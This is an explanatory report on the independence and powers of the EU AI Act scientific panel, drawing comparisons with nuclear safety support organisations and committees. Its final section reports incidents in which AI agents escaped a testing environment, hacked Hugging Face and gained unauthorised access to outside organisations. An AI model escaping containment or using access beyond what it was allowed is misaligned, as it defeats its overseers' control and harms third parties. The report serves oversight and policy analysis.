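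A TSO can avoid most of these conflicts by being part of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan. It then usually has one client, and the regulator doesn't need a contract for each analysis. But its engineers report within the organisation that makes the decision, and they may work in the same building as the managers who promised a schedule. The IAEA also warns that an internal TSO must take particular care to keep its knowledge current because it has no competitors.

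### The expert committees

France and Germany also have standing committees of experts, so their regulators can get a second opinion on the TSO's work. Before the 2025 merger, ASN consulted its permanent groups of experts on the most important cases. IRSN presented its technical assessment to the group, whose members discussed it with IRSN and the operator before giving ASN their own opinion. In Germany, the federal environment ministry appoints the members of the Reactor Safety Commission, who advise the ministry alongside their other jobs.

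This division makes sense because the TSO can spend months on one calculation, while the committee can ask whether it was the right calculation and compare the case with others its members have seen elsewhere.

The layers also influence each other. ETSON expects assessors to take account of earlier decisions by the regulator and its advisory committees, so a committee's opinion on one plant can shape the TSO's analysis of the next. The IAEA notes that TSO staff may sit on advisory groups, and that a regulator may set up such a group together with its TSO. TSO staff bring useful knowledge, but a committee is a weaker check on a TSO if several of its members come from that TSO. The French groups also included people from the nuclear industry, which raises the same difficulty as on the ACRS.

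### What the law requires and what TSOs promise

The guidance on TSOs is full of the word "shall", but it carries different weight in different documents. In the rules that the IAEA quotes from its general standard, GSR Part 1, the obligations fall on governments and regulators:

- The government must make arrangements for the regulator and its support organisations to build and maintain their expertise.
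- A regulator that sets up a dedicated support organisation must put clear limits on how far it controls and directs the work.
- There must be arrangements to prevent conflicts of interest. If the only available advice comes from a body with a potential conflict, the regulator must monitor the request and examine the advice for bias.

Even these are international standards rather than ordinary laws, and a country makes them enforceable by writing them into its own law. France gave IRSN a statutory basis in 2015 and set out its organisation and governance by decree in March 2016.

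Most of the other qualities expected of a TSO are stated principles. According to the IAEA's guidance, a TSO should be impartial, look for safety problems before the regulator asks, and encourage its staff to question things. It should also have independent management and set its own research goals, so that the regulator does not fully control it. These recommendations are the contributors' views, which the IAEA does not formally endorse. The contributors included staff from IRSN, GRS, Bel V and VTT, who knew the work well but also had an interest in recommending stable budgets and freedom from the regulator for organisations like theirs.

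ETSON's guide has the same standing, since the TSOs wrote it for themselves. It requires a TSO to avoid or suspend any assessment in which commercial, financial or other pressure could call the quality of its work into question. It also includes "the right to deliver opinions on its own initiative". That right would matter greatly for candour, but a network of TSOs cannot give its members legal powers. Whether a TSO can use the right depends on its national law, its contract with the regulator and whether it has money left for uncommissioned work.

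In a February 2023 statement on the renewed interest in nuclear power, ETSON (2023) argued that safety research and expert advice must stay closely connected. It also said that the IAEA requires regulators to base all their functions on independent technical work. The rules quoted in the IAEA's guidance require less. They cover conflicts of interest and the regulator's control over a support organisation, and they allow countries to put that organisation inside the regulator.

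### A small profession

TSOs recruit from the same few university departments as operators and regulators, so organisational separation cannot give them a separate pool of experts. In 2023 IRSN's staff taught about 1,200 hours of courses at universities, engineering schools and the INSTN, the training institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA). The CEA operates nuclear installations, and IRSN also bought studies from it. The high commissioner for atomic energy sat on the committee that guided IRSN's research.

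Such ties make it easier for a whole profession to share a mistake, though they don't show that anyone softened an opinion. If everyone learned the same method for estimating a once-in-10,000-years flood, the operator's engineer and the TSO's engineer can honestly disagree about every number in the calculation and both miss a flaw in the method. It is also awkward for engineers to criticise a former classmate or someone who may later interview them for a job.

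A growing industry makes the problem worse by competing for the same people. In 2023, IRSN was 53 full-time posts below its authorised level, which it blamed on recruitment difficulties in a tight job market and uncertainty about the planned reform.

TSOs have several safeguards against personal conflicts of interest. ETSON forbids people to assess work they took part in and requires someone else to verify each assessment. Some TSOs, including IRSN, have adopted codes of ethics. These measures do little about assumptions that the experts share. Research probably helps more there, because an experiment can show that a shared assumption is wrong. Research also lets a TSO train some of its own specialists. IRSN had 82 doctoral students and 27 postdoctoral researchers at the end of 2023, although they were not obliged to stay.

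Foreign colleagues are another safeguard. IRSN had 282 cooperation agreements in force, covering 38 countries, and the IAEA organises international reviews that can include TSOs. The IAEA reports that its 2018 conference in Brussels also promoted a method for countries to assess their own technical capabilities, though a country that assesses itself may overlook the same things as before. International networks also have insiders, who may come to share assumptions across borders. ETSON's members elected IRSN's director general as their president in June 2023, according to IRSN, and young experts from the member organisations meet through the network's junior staff programme.

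The difficulty is greatest in small countries. The IAEA acknowledges that a country with little nuclear activity or a new nuclear programme may struggle to maintain separate technical organisations for the operator and the regulator. Even an established TSO with 80 people may have only one or two who understand a particular subject, which makes independent verification difficult in-house. ETSON lets a TSO fill such gaps by working with others. A French or Finnish engineer who checks a Belgian calculation may have learned the same methods, but is less likely to have studied or worked with the people who produced it.

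## Who sits on the EU panel, and how independent of AI companies are they?

Members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI company while they serve. They may, however, have left one shortly before applying, own shares in one, or work for an organisation that tests such a company's models. The European Commission requires members to declare these ties publicly, and its officials decide which ones matter. How concerning the ties are depends on how many people understand the most capable models without having worked with the companies that build them.

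### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed them on 14 September. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included testing what models can do, measuring the computing power used to train them, chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training that make the model work). Candidates also had to submit a declaration of interests, and could add a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise.

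Hundreds of people applied, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Kai Zenner, who advises Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, but wrote in a personal capacity. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the application deadline. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. If a member leaves early, the Commission can appoint a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

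According to the European Commission's page on the panel, most members work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian, as vice-chair. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls them chair and vice-chair in his report on a meeting of 16 November 2026 with the Advisory Forum, the separate body through which companies and civil society groups advise the Commission.

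### Do national quotas cost expertise?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules on membership. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of the 27 EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three nationals on the panel, but the minimum applies only if the country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects.

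The Commission's list, as updated on 5 November 2026, breaks down like this:

| Nationality | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
| EU or EEA, three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EU or EEA, two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EU or EEA, one member each | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
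| Other countries | Canada, United Kingdom and United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

The panel has 49 members from EU and EEA countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member. Liechtenstein has none, which the rules allow if no qualified candidate applied.

Zenner objected to these quotas before the Commission made its choice. The member states had to approve the implementing regulation, and by his account they used that power to press for guaranteed seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would have someone ready to advise on the most advanced models, and he urged the Commission to use the exception to leave national quotas unfilled where necessary. He wanted world-renowned researchers, people who test models independently of the companies, and younger members who would do the work.

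The list allows a rough test of his objection. Guaranteeing each country a seat can have made a difference only for countries with exactly one member, since those with two or three supplied more than the minimum. At most 16 seats, about a quarter of the panel, can therefore have depended on the guarantee, and the true number is probably lower. For example, Ireland's only member is Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the other members nominated as chair, so it is hard to argue that he owes his place to a quota.

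The panel may have lost more expertise to the maximum of three members per country than to the minimum of one. Seven countries reached the maximum, including France and Germany, which have large research communities and may well have had a strong fourth candidate. The four-fifths rule may also have kept out some Americans or Britons, though the Commission filled only eleven of the twelve seats available to other nationalities.

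The quotas are much easier to fill, however, because they depend on nationality rather than on where someone works. Of the three Italians, one works at Oxford and another at Cambridge. Only Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online disinformation and polarisation at Sapienza University in Rome, lives and works in Italy, according to the Italian news site Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. One of the two Lithuanian members, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026). Malta can fill its seat without an advanced AI laboratory, because a qualified Maltese researcher may work anywhere in the world.

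Zenner also got some of what he asked for. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, holds one of the two Canadian seats, and the panel includes people whose job is testing models. But the list leaves out the applicants the Commission turned down, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the quotas excluded the kind of expertise Zenner had in mind. They might have if, for example, the best applicant on biological misuse was a third American.

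Nationality quotas also do little to stop members from coming from the same few institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The current members are Irish, Italian and Spanish, and the former members are Austrian and Finnish, so five countries' seats went to people with ties to the same centre. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of three more panel members, who are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. As in the nuclear profession, members with such similar backgrounds may share assumptions, in this case about which AI risks matter most.

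### What the independence rule forbids

Article 68 of the AI Act requires "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Article 10 of the implementing regulation makes this more specific by barring members, throughout their two-year term, from being employed by a provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

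The ban on current employment covers providers of any AI system, not only the developers of the most capable models. A member cannot work for OpenAI or for a small firm that sells AI software for reading X-rays.

Unlike the EU, the United Nations chose some AI company employees for its own AI panel. Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that the 40 people selected included a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still called the panel fully independent because its members would serve in a personal capacity. The EU also appoints its experts in a personal capacity, but it doesn't consider that enough to make them independent. Bengio, whom the UN also selected, meets both standards.

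The phrase "which could affect" leaves more room for judgment. The Commission's call for candidates omitted it and ruled out anyone who had a contract with a provider, either when applying or while serving. Taken literally, that would exclude every researcher who pays for a chatbot subscription, because a subscription is a contract. The qualifier avoids this. It also helps academics whose universities release AI systems, since such a university could count as a provider. But Commission officials then have to decide whether a contract for testing a model, or for a few days of advice, could affect a member's independence.

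Member states and the Commission apparently found the regulation's conflict-of-interest rules difficult to settle. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the final version differed significantly from an earlier draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

### What members must declare

The rule does not mention past employment and sets no waiting period, so an engineer could apply to the panel days after leaving an AI company. It also does not stop a member from joining a company as soon as her term ends, so she may spend two years advising on firms that she hopes will hire her.

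The declaration of interests is supposed to reveal most of what the rule allows. The form annexed to the Commission's call asks about the following:

- jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work during the past five years for any organisation with an interest in the panel's field
- decision-making roles in such organisations, and voting seats on their scientific advisory bodies, over the same period
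- research support over the same period, both for the candidate and for the institution where he or she works
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its voting rights
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- expert testimony and advocacy in the field during the past five years
- relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents

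These questions cover more than ties to AI companies. A grant from a charity or a government counts if the funder has an interest in the field, so the form can also reveal links to campaign groups and think tanks.

Some of the answers will tell a reader very little. Most large universities have probably taken money from a technology company in the past five years, so a professor may have to answer "yes" to the question on research support even if her own group received none of it. Her answer is then only as useful as the details she adds. The question on shares can miss large holdings, because its threshold applies to each company separately. A member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would have €45,000 in the industry and nothing to declare under that question. However, the form ends with a general question about anything else that might seem to undermine the candidate's independence,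 and a careful member would mention the shares there.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Commission officials review the form, and the AI Office checks public information such as the candidate's publications. If they find a conflict of interest, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as barring her from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from a vote. Members must update their declarations before appointment and whenever their circumstances change, but they don't have to confirm each year that nothing has changed.

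The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest only while they are serving, and it promised applicants technical measures to keep the forms out of search results. Someone who wanted to check in 2030 whether a member who wrote a 2027 opinion had a conflict of interest might no longer find the form.

### Ties to companies and to those who test their models

The Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations in one file. Its page on the panel does not give the number of members who declare ties to AI companies or to organisations that evaluate models. The page describes members only by type of workplace, and "academia" can include both professors who have never dealt with an AI company and professors who left one last year.

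Some members' careers are well known, however, and show what the rule permits. Miles Brundage, an American member, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Jacob Hilton, a British member, did research there before moving to the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. None of this conflicts with the rule, which covers only members' current employment and contracts. The same experience also qualifies them to advise on such models.

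Work for an evaluation organisation is the hardest case for the rule. A company may give such an organisation early access to a new model so that its researchers can look for dangerous abilities. Because the agreement is with the organisation, a researcher there is not employed by the company and has no personal contract with it. Article 10 would not obviously apply to her, even if the company paid for the work. Yet her employer may depend on the company for access to the next model, and a harsh opinion from her on the panel could put that access at risk.

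The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and evaluation organisations will get more work if the Office demands more outside testing. A member from one of these organisations could therefore have reasons to be too enthusiastic about testing in general, as well as too gentle with a particular company. This does not show that anyone has given biased advice, but a rule that covers only ties to providers would miss the interest in more testing.

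The AI Office is already working on the same problem for the evaluators companies bring in to test their models. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, calls for evaluators free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office described its views as open to change. The scores are not meant for panel members, but the Office could reasonably use them to judge a member's employer, which would close much of the gap in Article 10.

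### Should people with industry ties be on the panel at all?

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues for excluding experts with conflicts of interest from the panel. It is a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which campaigns on digital rights. ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that officials could not "manage" conflicts of interest in such an environment and so had to eliminate them. It suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

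ICCL also warned that if the panel was not objectively impartial, companies would go to court and overturn decisions based on its advice. It cited a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceutical case. This could happen even if no member was actually biased, because a court may also consider whether there are reasonable grounds to doubt the panel's impartiality. A company could also object to an expert whose ties might make them too harsh, such as one who had worked for its main competitor.

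Zenner disagreed, pointing out that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. He thought this was acceptable as long as the panel had enough members without such ties and was impartial as a group.

Excluding such people would make it harder for a regulator to judge companies' test results. Suppose a company reports that its model failed every test of whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. An expert who has run such tests would ask whether the testers first removed the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, how many attempts they made, and whether the model could search the internet. If the testers left the refusals in place, made only two attempts and gave the model no internet access, the test shows very little.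 A good scientist without this experience might think of the same questions, but would probably take longer and miss some.

After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests for details of every such incident, any effect on the EU, and the changes the companies had made since. Someone who has worked at one of these companies has a better idea of which records exist and what they are called, but may also have friends there or own shares in the company.

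In its letter, ICCL assured the Commission that it would easily find excellent academics without conflicts of interest, since the EU and its member states fund the best ones. But ICCL also quoted an American official's remark that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare. If companies have captured as much of academia as ICCL fears, finding 60 excellent experts without conflicts cannot be easy.

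Zenner's idea that the group can be impartial even if some members are not suits qualified alerts better than ordinary tasks. A qualified alert needs a majority of the whole panel, so a handful of members with ties to AI companies could not force one through or easily stop it. Ordinary tasks normally go to a rapporteur and two contributors, so one member with a conflict of interest makes up a third of the team, and the other 57 panel members may know too little about the file to correct her.

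Keeping such experts on the panel but away from particular files seems better than excluding them or letting them work on everything. A former OpenAI employee can help design a method for measuring computing power without much risk, but she should not be the rapporteur on whether an OpenAI model is dangerous, at least for some years. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission can usually find someone else, although this will be harder in a subject that only three or four of them know well.

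The Commission must consider possible conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, and it can bar a panel member from a discussion or a vote. But nothing in the regulation automatically keeps a member away from a former employer's models, and neither the regulation nor the call requires the Commission to publish the restrictions it imposes. Outsiders can read that a member once worked for a company, but they may not be able to tell whether she took part in the panel's work on it.

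Members of the US reactor committee, the ACRS, may consult for the nuclear industry during their terms, but they face firmer rules than EU panel members on shareholdings, yearly disclosure and recusal. The EU forbids its members to do such work for AI companies, bars current industry employees from the panel, and relies more on officials' judgment for everything else. The IAEA recommends that nuclear support organisations serving both regulators and industry use separate teams for each. The EU has no equivalent rule, which matters for panel members whose employers test models for AI companies.

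The EU's stricter rule on current work also affects who can afford to serve. Panel members are paid only for certain tasks, so most need another income, and that income cannot come from an AI company if the contract could affect their independence. This favours people with a university or non-profit salary, which probably helps explain why academics dominate the panel.

### Who has power over the members?

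The AI Act forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including companies, the Commission and their own governments, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission still has considerable power over who sits on the panel and how they work.

The European Commission decides how many experts to appoint, after consulting the AI Board, and then chooses them. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair. Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, the panel's members recommend two people from among themselves for these posts by simple majority, but the regulation does not require the Commission to accept their recommendation. Members of the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) elect their own chairman.

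The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member who no longer meets the requirements on independence or confidentiality. It does not allow dismissal for disagreeing with the AI Office. On paper, this protects panel members better than ACRS members, whose statute does not limit the grounds for dismissal. However, the call for candidates also allows the Commission to remove members on a vaguer ground, that they can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations.

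The Commission would rarely need to dismiss a member, because it could decline to renew her term. Terms last only two years, half as long as on the ACRS, and neither the regulation nor the call sets criteria for renewing them. A member who embarrassed the AI Office at the end of 2027 would need the Commission, which the Office is part of, to renew her appointment about six months later. Non-renewal requires no finding of misconduct, and the Commission would have no obvious duty to explain it. This matters more for members who badly want to stay. A younger researcher who values the appointment for her career may be less blunt than a professor with a permanent post and little to gain from the panel.

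The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. Besides giving administrative support, the secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the panel's rules of procedure. The members adopt those rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. The secretariat could therefore block, for example, a stricter recusal rule that most members wanted.

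The AI Office receives the panel's advice, helps to run its secretariat and polices its members' conflicts of interest. Under Article 10 it can also dismiss a member who breaches the independence rules. The American system separates these roles somewhat better, because the NRC staff whose work the ACRS reviews do not appoint the committee's members. The Joint Research Centre also helps to run the EU panel's secretariat, which may give the panel a little distance from the AI Office, but the centre is itself part of the Commission.

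## What can the EU panel do, and what follows a qualified alert?

The EU's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous AI model without being asked. If at least 31 of the 60 members vote for a warning, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it. The panel's rules do not oblige the Office to explain a decision not to act.

### The panel's tasks

Warnings are only one part of the panel's job under Article 68(3) of the AI Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists five tasks that concern general-purpose models:

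- alerting the AI Office to possible risks from these models
- helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing them
- advising on which models have systemic risk
- advising on how to classify various other general-purpose models and systems
- helping to develop tools and templates

The panel also supports market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale. These authorities must apply to the AI Office for the panel's help, and the Office considers whether the request is necessary and whether the panel has time for it. The European Commission's 2025 call for candidates also lists helping the AI Office with the Union safeguard procedure, which the Commission uses when one country restricts an AI system and another objects.

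For each task, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. Under Article 7 of the Commission's implementing regulation, members may also prepare alerts and other work on their own initiative at any time. On paper, this gives them more freedom to choose their subjects than the ACRS.

Members can also gather some evidence in public. If at least three of them want a hearing with companies, researchers or campaigners, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Attendance is voluntary, so a company with something to hide would presumably stay away or have a lawyer speak for it.

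### The alert and the powers behind it

*Article 90*, published online by the European Commission, allows the panel to send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. The alert must include a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

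"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, so the panel does not have to prove that a model is dangerous, but the danger has to be specific. Evidence that a particular model helps people break into hospital networks across several countries would probably qualify, but a general fear that models are improving too quickly would not.

The second ground covers models that should have been classified as posing systemic risk but were not. For example, a provider might claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, the legal threshold. A panel member who learns that the provider used 6,000 chips for 50 days, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, can calculate that training took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The panel could then alert the AI Office, and the Commission could designate the model under Article 52. The provider would then have extra duties, such as reporting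 serious incidents.

Other measures become progressively more intrusive. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model and may use panel members to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers with inadequate safety measures can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

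The Commission can use most of these powers without an alert. An alert adds a deadline, plus the embarrassment of ignoring a majority of its own experts if the matter ever becomes public. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, although the Commission's recital on the panel makes the response sound automatic by referring to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The AI Office meets its deadline if it launches any measure under Articles 91 to 93, even a letter asking the provider for documents.

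### A case from suspicion to decision

An invented case shows how the steps in the implementing regulation work together. A company sells a model in the EU and reports that, in its own tests, the model could not break into well-defended computer networks. Two university researchers then publish a test in which the model broke into a copy of a hospital's patient records system. A panel member who is already the rapporteur for a cyber risk task requested by the AI Office wants to see the company's full test records.

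She first needs a third of the panel's members, or 20 out of 60, to authorise the request. She must also show that she cannot do her task without the records and that she is asking for no more than the task requires. The second condition is awkward because she must precisely describe documents she has never seen. The AI Office can call a request for everything disproportionate, but if she asks only for the final test results, she may miss the attempts that the company left out.

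The AI Office has two weeks to grant or refuse the request. It weighs the rapporteur's need for the records against the company's trade secrets, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, it prepares a formal information request, which the Commission sends to the company. The AI Office then gives the rapporteur and her two contributors, but no one else on the panel, temporary access to the records through a secure system. Before she gets access, the rapporteur must describe how she will keep the records confidential and declare that she will use them only for the stated purpose. The Office can still withhold the records if it foresees a security risk.

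The records show the model broke in during 11 of 50 attempts. The company had excluded those 11 because a tester had given the model hints. The rapporteur and contributors think real attackers would give hints too, so they draft an alert. They need 31 votes, a majority of all the members, not just of those who take part. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as consent.

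When the alert arrives, the AI Office has another two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert. If it decides to launch one, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure.

The AI Office can lengthen both two-week periods by asking for more information. Each period runs from the day the Office receives a complete request or alert. Once the Office asks for more information, the file no longer counts as complete, and the two weeks start again when the answer arrives.

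The table below assumes that the company takes four weeks to send its records and that the panel takes two weeks to draft and adopt the alert. The right-hand column also assumes that the AI Office asks one question the day before each of its two deadlines, and that the panel answers the first in five days and the second in seven.

| Step | Day, with no questions | Day, with two questions |
|---|---|---|
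| Rapporteur submits the request, with 20 authorisations | 0 | 0 |
| AI Office grants the request | 14 | 32 |
| Company sends its records | 42 | 60 |
| Panel adopts the alert, with 31 votes | 56 | 74 |
| AI Office launches a measure or closes the alert | 70 | 108 |

Two questions add 38 days. The panel spends 12 of those days writing answers, and restarting the clock adds the other 26. There is no limit on the number of questions. An official could ask them out of honest doubt or to stall, and the panel could not easily tell which.

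The rapporteur could have gone much faster without the company's records. An alert can rest on public evidence, and the hospital test alone might give the panel reason to suspect a concrete risk. All 60 members could read that test before they voted, and the AI Office could then use its own powers to get the records. The system may mostly work this way, with the panel raising suspicions and the Office investigating them. But this works only for dangers that leave some public trace, and a new danger may show up first in a company's internal tests.

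### Weak points in the rules

If the panel relies on confidential records, most members must vote without seeing them. Even if the rapporteur and both contributors vote for the alert, the other 28 votes must come from people who have not read the main evidence. Those members can ask the three what they found, but it is unclear how much the three may tell them. All 60 members have signed declarations of confidentiality, but only the rapporteur and contributors may have access to the records, and fully describing a document reveals much of its content. A careful scientist might reasonably refuse to accuse a company without having read the main evidence.

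The rapporteur's declaration may also cause a problem, because she promised in it to use the records only for the purpose stated in her request. If that purpose was to advise on ways of testing models for hacking ability, she may not be free to use them in an alert about this model. She could avoid this by naming a possible alert in the request, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks, but she would have to think of it before she knew whether there was anything to report.

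The invented case was also easier because she was already a rapporteur. Only a rapporteur can ask for a company's documents, and the members cannot appoint one. Article 7 of the implementing regulation says that the Commission makes the appointment, while Article 15 implies that the secretariat does. Neither article guarantees a rapporteur for an alert that members begin on their own initiative. If the Commission does not appoint one, the members can still write the alert but cannot request evidence for it. The drafters may not have considered this situation, and the panel and the Commission could settle it with a sentence in the rules of procedure.

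The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so alerts that members start themselves appear to be unpaid. It reimburses travel expenses separately, within the limits of its budget. A determined academic may well write an alert in their own time, but an expert could earn a fee for designing the AI Office's test templates and nothing for warning it about a model it has overlooked. Members whose employers let them do this work on salary will find it easier, so unpaid alerts may reflect the priorities of a few universities and non-profit organisations. The NRC, by comparison, pays ACRS members for each day they work.

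The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for documents. Oddly, Article 19 does not require reasons when the Office closes a qualified alert. So 31 members who warn of a danger to the whole EU may be told only that the Office has closed the file, even though 20 members would be entitled to an explanation if it refused their request for a company's test records. EU law has a general duty to give reasons for legal acts, but it is doubtful whether closing an alert counts as one.

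National governments might not hear about an alert that the AI Office closes without action either. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for documents and what the Office decided about them. For alerts, the implementing regulation requires it to inform the Board only before launching a measure. A closed alert could therefore remain unknown to everyone except the Office and the panel.

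Whether the public would learn of an alert depends on the interpretation of Article 12. The secretariat must publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in its tasks, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". An alert is arguably an opinion, since it contains the panel's reasoned view and is one of its listed tasks. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and has the panel send them through a secure interface, which suggests that the drafters expected them to stay private. The exception for strategic interests could also cover many alerts, especially those about a European company that governments wanted to succeed. The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, would presumably make the initial decision on whether to publish.

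### Why the Commission might want these limits

The case for restricting documents is strong. A provider's test records may contain the exact steps by which a model broke into a network, and its training records may be very valuable to a competitor. Each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three readers and about 45% with 60. Wider access would also give companies a better argument for handing over as little as possible.

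A mistaken alert could do harm too. The European Commission's regulation requires a majority vote because of the "possible implications" of an alert for a provider. Customers might cancel contracts after hearing that a majority of the EU's experts suspected a model was dangerous, even if the AI Office cleared it two weeks later. Requiring 31 votes makes such damage less likely. It also protects the panel, since the Office would stop taking its alerts seriously after a few badly founded ones. Publishing an accurate alert before the provider has fixed the fault could also help attackers find it.

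These arguments justify some of the limits much better than others. Trade secrets are a good reason to keep test records from 57 members, but they have nothing to do with pay, and they don't justify letting the AI Office close an alert without giving the panel reasons, which it could share in confidence. The fear of mistakes is also a weaker argument than it looks, because the panel can correct or withdraw an alert through the interface it uses to send one, and an alert by itself imposes no obligations on the provider.

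A better compromise on evidence would be for the rapporteur to write a summary without trade secrets or attack instructions, which the AI Office would check and send to every member before the vote. The panel may add detailed procedures for alerts to its own rules, so this would not need a change in the law, though it would need the secretariat's agreement.

In US reactor reviews, the NRC's staff publish replies when the ACRS's public letters recommend changes, although the committee's statute does not require this. The AI Office could likewise make a practice of answering alerts, but it could drop a voluntary practice more easily than a legal duty. The ACRS also benefits from writing a letter on every new power reactor, because a letter does not in itself imply that anything is wrong and members can raise a moderate doubt in a favourable review. The EU panel sends an alert only when it suspects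 a problem, which makes each alert more dramatic and probably makes members more reluctant to vote for one.

### What the panel has done since June 2026

The panel began work shortly before its regulator gained enforcement powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the AI Office's enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Providers had already been under legal obligations for a year (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines before then.

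The first serious test came from two companies' own experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials who said both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. At that point, just before the new powers took effect, the officials had not decided whether to follow up formally.

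By early October the Commission had confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety and possible copyright infringement. Inside IT reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, then named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited Euronews as reporting that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office had found insufficient. She had not independently verified this.

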